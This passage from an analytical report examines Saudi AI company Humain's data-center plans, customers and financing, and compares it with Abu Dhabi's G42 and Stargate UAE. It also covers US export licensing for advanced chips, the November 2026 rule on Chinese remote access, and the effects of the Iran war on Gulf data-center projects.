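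Nebius, an AI cloud company, signed a preliminary framework for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, half of the capacity under construction there, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. The unnamed American customer in Humain's latest Nvidia plan would take another 50 MW, but that agreement wasn't final either. With xAI's 500 MW, the deals with known sizes total up to 600 MW, a fifth of the 3 GW target. The total would be lower if the unnamed customer is xAI.

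Other users have given no figures. Aramco plans to use Humain's data centers for AI in its industrial operations. The Ministry of Commerce already rents computing power. More government work should follow, because Saudi policy favors cloud services for public bodies and data rules encourage them to keep information in the country. Le Maistre describes Humain's agreements with Microsoft and the French AI company Mistral as broad collaborations. Humain can also use some capacity to train and run its own models, though that brings in no rent.

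Amin has claimed that Humain had sold all of its existing capacity and everything under construction, with only about 1% of its customers in Saudi Arabia, according to Particle.news' *Saudi AI Firm Humain Says Capacity Is Sold Out*. The page is an undated automated summary, but it describes the Riyadh and Dammam sites as due to open in early 2026, so the claim probably dates from 2025, when Humain had much less under construction. Selling out the first sites would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence that customers will want 3 GW.

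Hancock questions whether foreign customers will sign long contracts in a region at war. Humain has said its schedule is on track despite the war between the United States and Iran. This addresses construction, but customers also have to believe that their service will keep running.

Lenders will want to see those contracts. Infra's published criteria require a project to have customers for at least half of its capacity, either signed or in advanced negotiations, before the financing is complete. A framework like the one with Nebius might qualify if the talks go well, but no similar agreement is public for most of the 3 GW.

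The stock listing depends on customers too. Davis argues that it would bring in permanent capital and audited accounts, and make Humain's debt cheaper. But he worries that if Humain lists in 2029, most of its spending will still lie ahead, so investors would be paying for data centers that don't exist yet. Humain does not appear to have responded to this concern. As of September, it had not set a timetable or size for the offering, according to Arab News, so it could still wait until more of its sites are open.

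## How does Saudi Arabia compare with Abu Dhabi, and what does Washington allow?

Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has more money behind its AI companies than Saudi Arabia does, and it has a large site close to opening. It also has easier access to American chips. G42, its main AI company, has been able to buy advanced chips without a US export license since July 2026, while Humain still needs one. Saudi Arabia's main advantages are land, electricity and a bigger home market.

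| | Saudi Arabia | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Lead company | Humain | G42 |
| State investors | PIF and Aramco | Mubadala and MGX |
| Largest planned campus | 6 GW at Al-Saad | 5 GW UAE-US AI Campus |
| First capacity there | 100 MW, inviting bids | 200 MW, due by the end of 2026 |
| Main foreign partners | Nvidia, AMD, AWS, xAI | OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Microsoft |
| Best-known model | ALLaM | Falcon |
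| US licenses for advanced chips | Required | Not required for G42 until April 2027 |

### Companies and money

Each country's lead AI company answers to a senior member of its ruling family. The crown prince chairs Humain. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. G42 already has outside shareholders, including Microsoft and the sovereign fund Mubadala.

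Abu Dhabi's other big investor is MGX, a state-backed company that invests in AI around the world. It has raised $49 billion for an AI fund and aims for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. The public money behind Humain, from Aramco and the Infra loans, totals about $3.3 billion.

That comparison makes Abu Dhabi look stronger than it is, because much of MGX's money goes abroad. In July 2026 a group including MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock bought Aligned, a US data center company, at an enterprise value of $40 billion (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). The purchase gives Abu Dhabi a share of the profits from American data centers but adds no capacity in Abu Dhabi.

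### Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus is the closest equivalent to Humain's planned campus at Al-Saad. President Trump and the UAE's president attended the UAE campus's unveiling in May 2025, two days after Trump's visit to Riyadh. G42 would lead American partners in building 5 GW of capacity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

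The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The first 200 MW is due to open in 2026. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) repeated that date in June, but no report of the opening had turned up by 5 December.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's database of data centers, lists the site at 0 MW, but its newest satellite image is from November 2025, when two buildings were partly finished. Epoch AI expects the two buildings to provide 200 MW in December 2026 and the site's full 1 GW to be running around January 2028. If the first date holds, this one site in Abu Dhabi will probably have more AI capacity than all of Humain's sites combined.

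The two countries are closer in ordinary data center capacity. Alvarez & Marsal's per-person estimate implies roughly 550 MW for the UAE's 11 million people, compared with a Saudi total of 467 MW.

Stargate UAE's budget also suggests that Humain's may be too low. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE's 1 GW will cost $37.9 billion, while the official figure is $30 billion. At those rates, Humain's 3 GW target would cost $90 billion to $114 billion, well above the $60 billion to $70 billion that the Saudi contracts imply.

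### Power, models and customers

Saudi Arabia's clearest advantage over Abu Dhabi is electricity. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Saudi Arabia generates more than twice as much electricity as the UAE, so a campus of similar size would use a smaller share of its supply. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* also lists land and cheap energy among the kingdom's strengths. But Humain still has to get the power to its sites. In August 2025 it was in talks with the energy minister and power companies about supplying its planned 6 GW, according to Semafor's *PIF’s AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*.

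Abu Dhabi started earlier on language models. Its Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center, released a Falcon model with 180 billion parameters in 2023, two years before Humain launched its chatbot on the much smaller ALLaM 34B. G42 has a separate Arabic model, Jais. The 2023 release doesn't show who is ahead now, and Humain's new humain-m3 is larger than that Falcon model.

G42 and Humain want many of the same customers. *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has presented AI services as a possible export for the UAE. Humain also plans to sell abroad, where it expects to sell most of its computing power. So far the two companies have attracted different American AI developers, with OpenAI in Abu Dhabi and xAI in Saudi Arabia.

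OpenAI's ties to Abu Dhabi go beyond the data center. In November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements there on uses of AI that range from government permits to Mubadala's investments (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). OpenAI therefore has several reasons to remain Abu Dhabi's customer. xAI's plan in Saudi Arabia is half the size of Stargate UAE.

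Humain and G42 also buy from the same suppliers, chiefly Nvidia and AMD. There is little evidence that one company's order has left the other with fewer chips. For now, the difference between them is how easily each can get permission to import the chips.

### Why the chips need a license

The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 because the chips can be used to train models for weapons, cyberattacks and intelligence work. A year later, it extended the license requirement to countries including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, out of concern that China would get chips or computing power through those countries.

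In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration dropped it on 13 May 2025, the day of Humain's first Nvidia and AMD deals. Goldman (2025) reported in *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* that on the same day Trump granted Humain and G42 more access to American chips.

Humain and G42 still needed licenses, but the US government was now inclined to grant them. Commerce had stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement except for certain groups of countries. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both in one of those groups, D:4, because of missile technology concerns.

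Six months later, on 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave both companies their first approvals, authorizing Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, the figure in Humain's latest Nvidia plan, each company's chips would need about 80 MW.

The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not describe. It said only that it was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance. According to AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*, G42 says it will run its chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system it developed and Commerce approved. Outsiders can't judge how strict either arrangement is without seeing the conditions.

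Humain may soon reach its limit. The first 18,000 Nvidia chips and the 6,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in its October 2026 plan would leave room for 11,000 more. The same plan includes about 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, each more powerful than a GB300. Humain will probably need another approval for those, unless it already has an unannounced one or its American customer gets the license.

### The UAE's A:5 status

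On 10 July 2026 Commerce moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, a group made up mostly of close US allies. The UAE is the first Arab country in the group, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). Commerce cited the UAE's investments of over $1 trillion in the United States and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February.

The new status does not free all chip sales to the UAE. Commerce kept the license requirement for advanced chips and exempted a list of buyers, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

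- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

MGX is not on the list, but Commerce "intends to favorably review" license applications that involve it. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide.

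Hancock noted that Saudi Arabia did not have A:5 status on 9 September, and no report of a change has turned up since. This puts Humain at a disadvantage even with its own partners. Amazon and xAI can send advanced chips to their data centers in the UAE without a license, but would need one to send them to the AI Zone in Riyadh or the planned 500 MW site.

The UAE's advantage may not last. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out that Washington can reverse the change quickly because it is purely administrative. G42's exemption also has an unusual condition that requires G42 and Core42 to apply again to keep it if they have not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027.

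### Would American shareholders help?

G42's executives have held early talks with US companies about selling a majority stake, according to a Bloomberg report that Hancock cites. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, a Washington advisory firm, told her that G42 and Humain can keep their access to American technology by bringing in outside capital, and possibly American majority owners. He thinks Humain is bringing in investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington.

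The argument is convincing for G42, because the deadline gives it a direct reason to sell. But Commerce has not said what would make G42 a US company. A majority stake might be enough, or G42 might also have to move its headquarters.

The case for Humain is weaker. PIF and Aramco own all of it, and nothing suggests they plan to give up control. Selling a minority stake to Americans or listing in New York wouldn't make Humain an American company, though it might still help, since audited accounts and US investors would make it easier to supervise. But Humain needs outside money to build its data centers anyway, so its search for investors isn't good evidence of a plan to please Washington.

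### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could rent them in another country. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted this. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to supply significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and applies to data centers anywhere in the world.

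The threshold is low for a company like Humain. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and numerical precision. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, rates about 15,800, so around 760 of them reach the threshold, and they would need only about a megawatt of power. The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.

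For Gulf operators, the rule has several consequences:

- They have to find out who owns their customers, including indirectly.
- If they start supplying a Chinese company after the chips arrive, they need a license then.
- If they were already doing so, they have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

G42's exemption does not free it from the November restriction. Commerce specified in July that companies on the UAE list must still follow its rules on how chips are used and by whom, and the restriction is one of those rules. Commerce may also downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, which could mean the UAE loses its A:5 status.

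Humain has a particular reason to be careful, because the Chinese developer MiniMax built Humain's newest Arabic model. Running the finished model for Saudi customers probably doesn't count as supplying MiniMax, but Humain could well need a license to rent MiniMax the chips to train another one.

### The dispute over chip sales to the Gulf

The Trump administration argues that the sales spread American technology and strengthen the country's lead in AI. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes them as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and lists the precedent they set as a benefit to the United States. OpenAI argued in January 2025 that Gulf capital would go to China if it didn't go into American AI infrastructure. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument because it needs investors and is now a partner in Stargate UAE.

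Supporters can point out that, according to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed in return to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centers in the United States. Humain's position is less clear, given its deal with MiniMax.

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that some partnerships with the Gulf make sense. She told Goldman she worries that the United States will give up its restrictions for short-term deals. Gulf states have energy, capital and governments that can approve projects quickly, and they may eventually not need American help. She thinks Washington has strong leverage and should use it. Part of that leverage comes from licenses, which let Washington refuse the next shipment, though it can't easily take back chips already in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi.

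Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the July rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its national security risks. There were also questions about a conflict of interest. MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). This doesn't prove that the investment influenced the rule, but it makes the promise to favor MGX's applications hard to justify to a skeptic.

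Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Supervised sales have some merit, since a company that depends on US approval for its next chips has a good reason not to pass the ones it already has to China. This incentive works only if Washington can detect violations and is willing to punish a close partner.

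Another objection is that Gulf governments might use the chips for surveillance. AI makes it much cheaper to search through messages, calls and video, and neither country's government answers to voters. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked both governments to spyware on the phones of Al Jazeera journalists. The November rule doesn't address this risk, because it deals with Chinese customers. The July rule arguably increases it, since UAE government agencies can now buy the chips without a license.

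In May 2024, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to explain how they would handle severe risks from their models. G42 published its framework in 2025. Humain did not exist when they signed, and it is unclear whether it has published a comparable policy. Humain plans to finish safety training before it releases the weights of humain-m3, which is a good sign, but outsiders can't tell from this what standard the model has to meet.

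### What the war with Iran changed

The war began in February 2026 with US and Israeli strikes on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. AWS's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to The Straits Times.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war.

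The UAE is now likely to spread the 5 GW over several places instead of building one campus of 26 square kilometers, according to four of Reuters' sources. Officials are considering underground buildings, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, and air defenses against drones and missiles. The sources expect the first phase to go ahead at the original site with some extra protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned but that the details are under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project.

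Like Humain, the builders in Abu Dhabi have continued their projects. They took steps to protect workers at the height of the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The article also warns that the projects in both countries depend on foreign partners and could become more expensive.

Saudi Arabia may be somewhat better placed to adapt. Humain had already planned sites hundreds of kilometers apart, and Oxagon, on the Red Sea, is much farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi is, though Dammam is on the Gulf coast. Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the region, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had sold themselves as safe havens. He expects every country there to look for ways to protect its infrastructure and reassure investors. Such protection would raise the cost of Humain's data centers, which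 it hasn't yet found the money to build.
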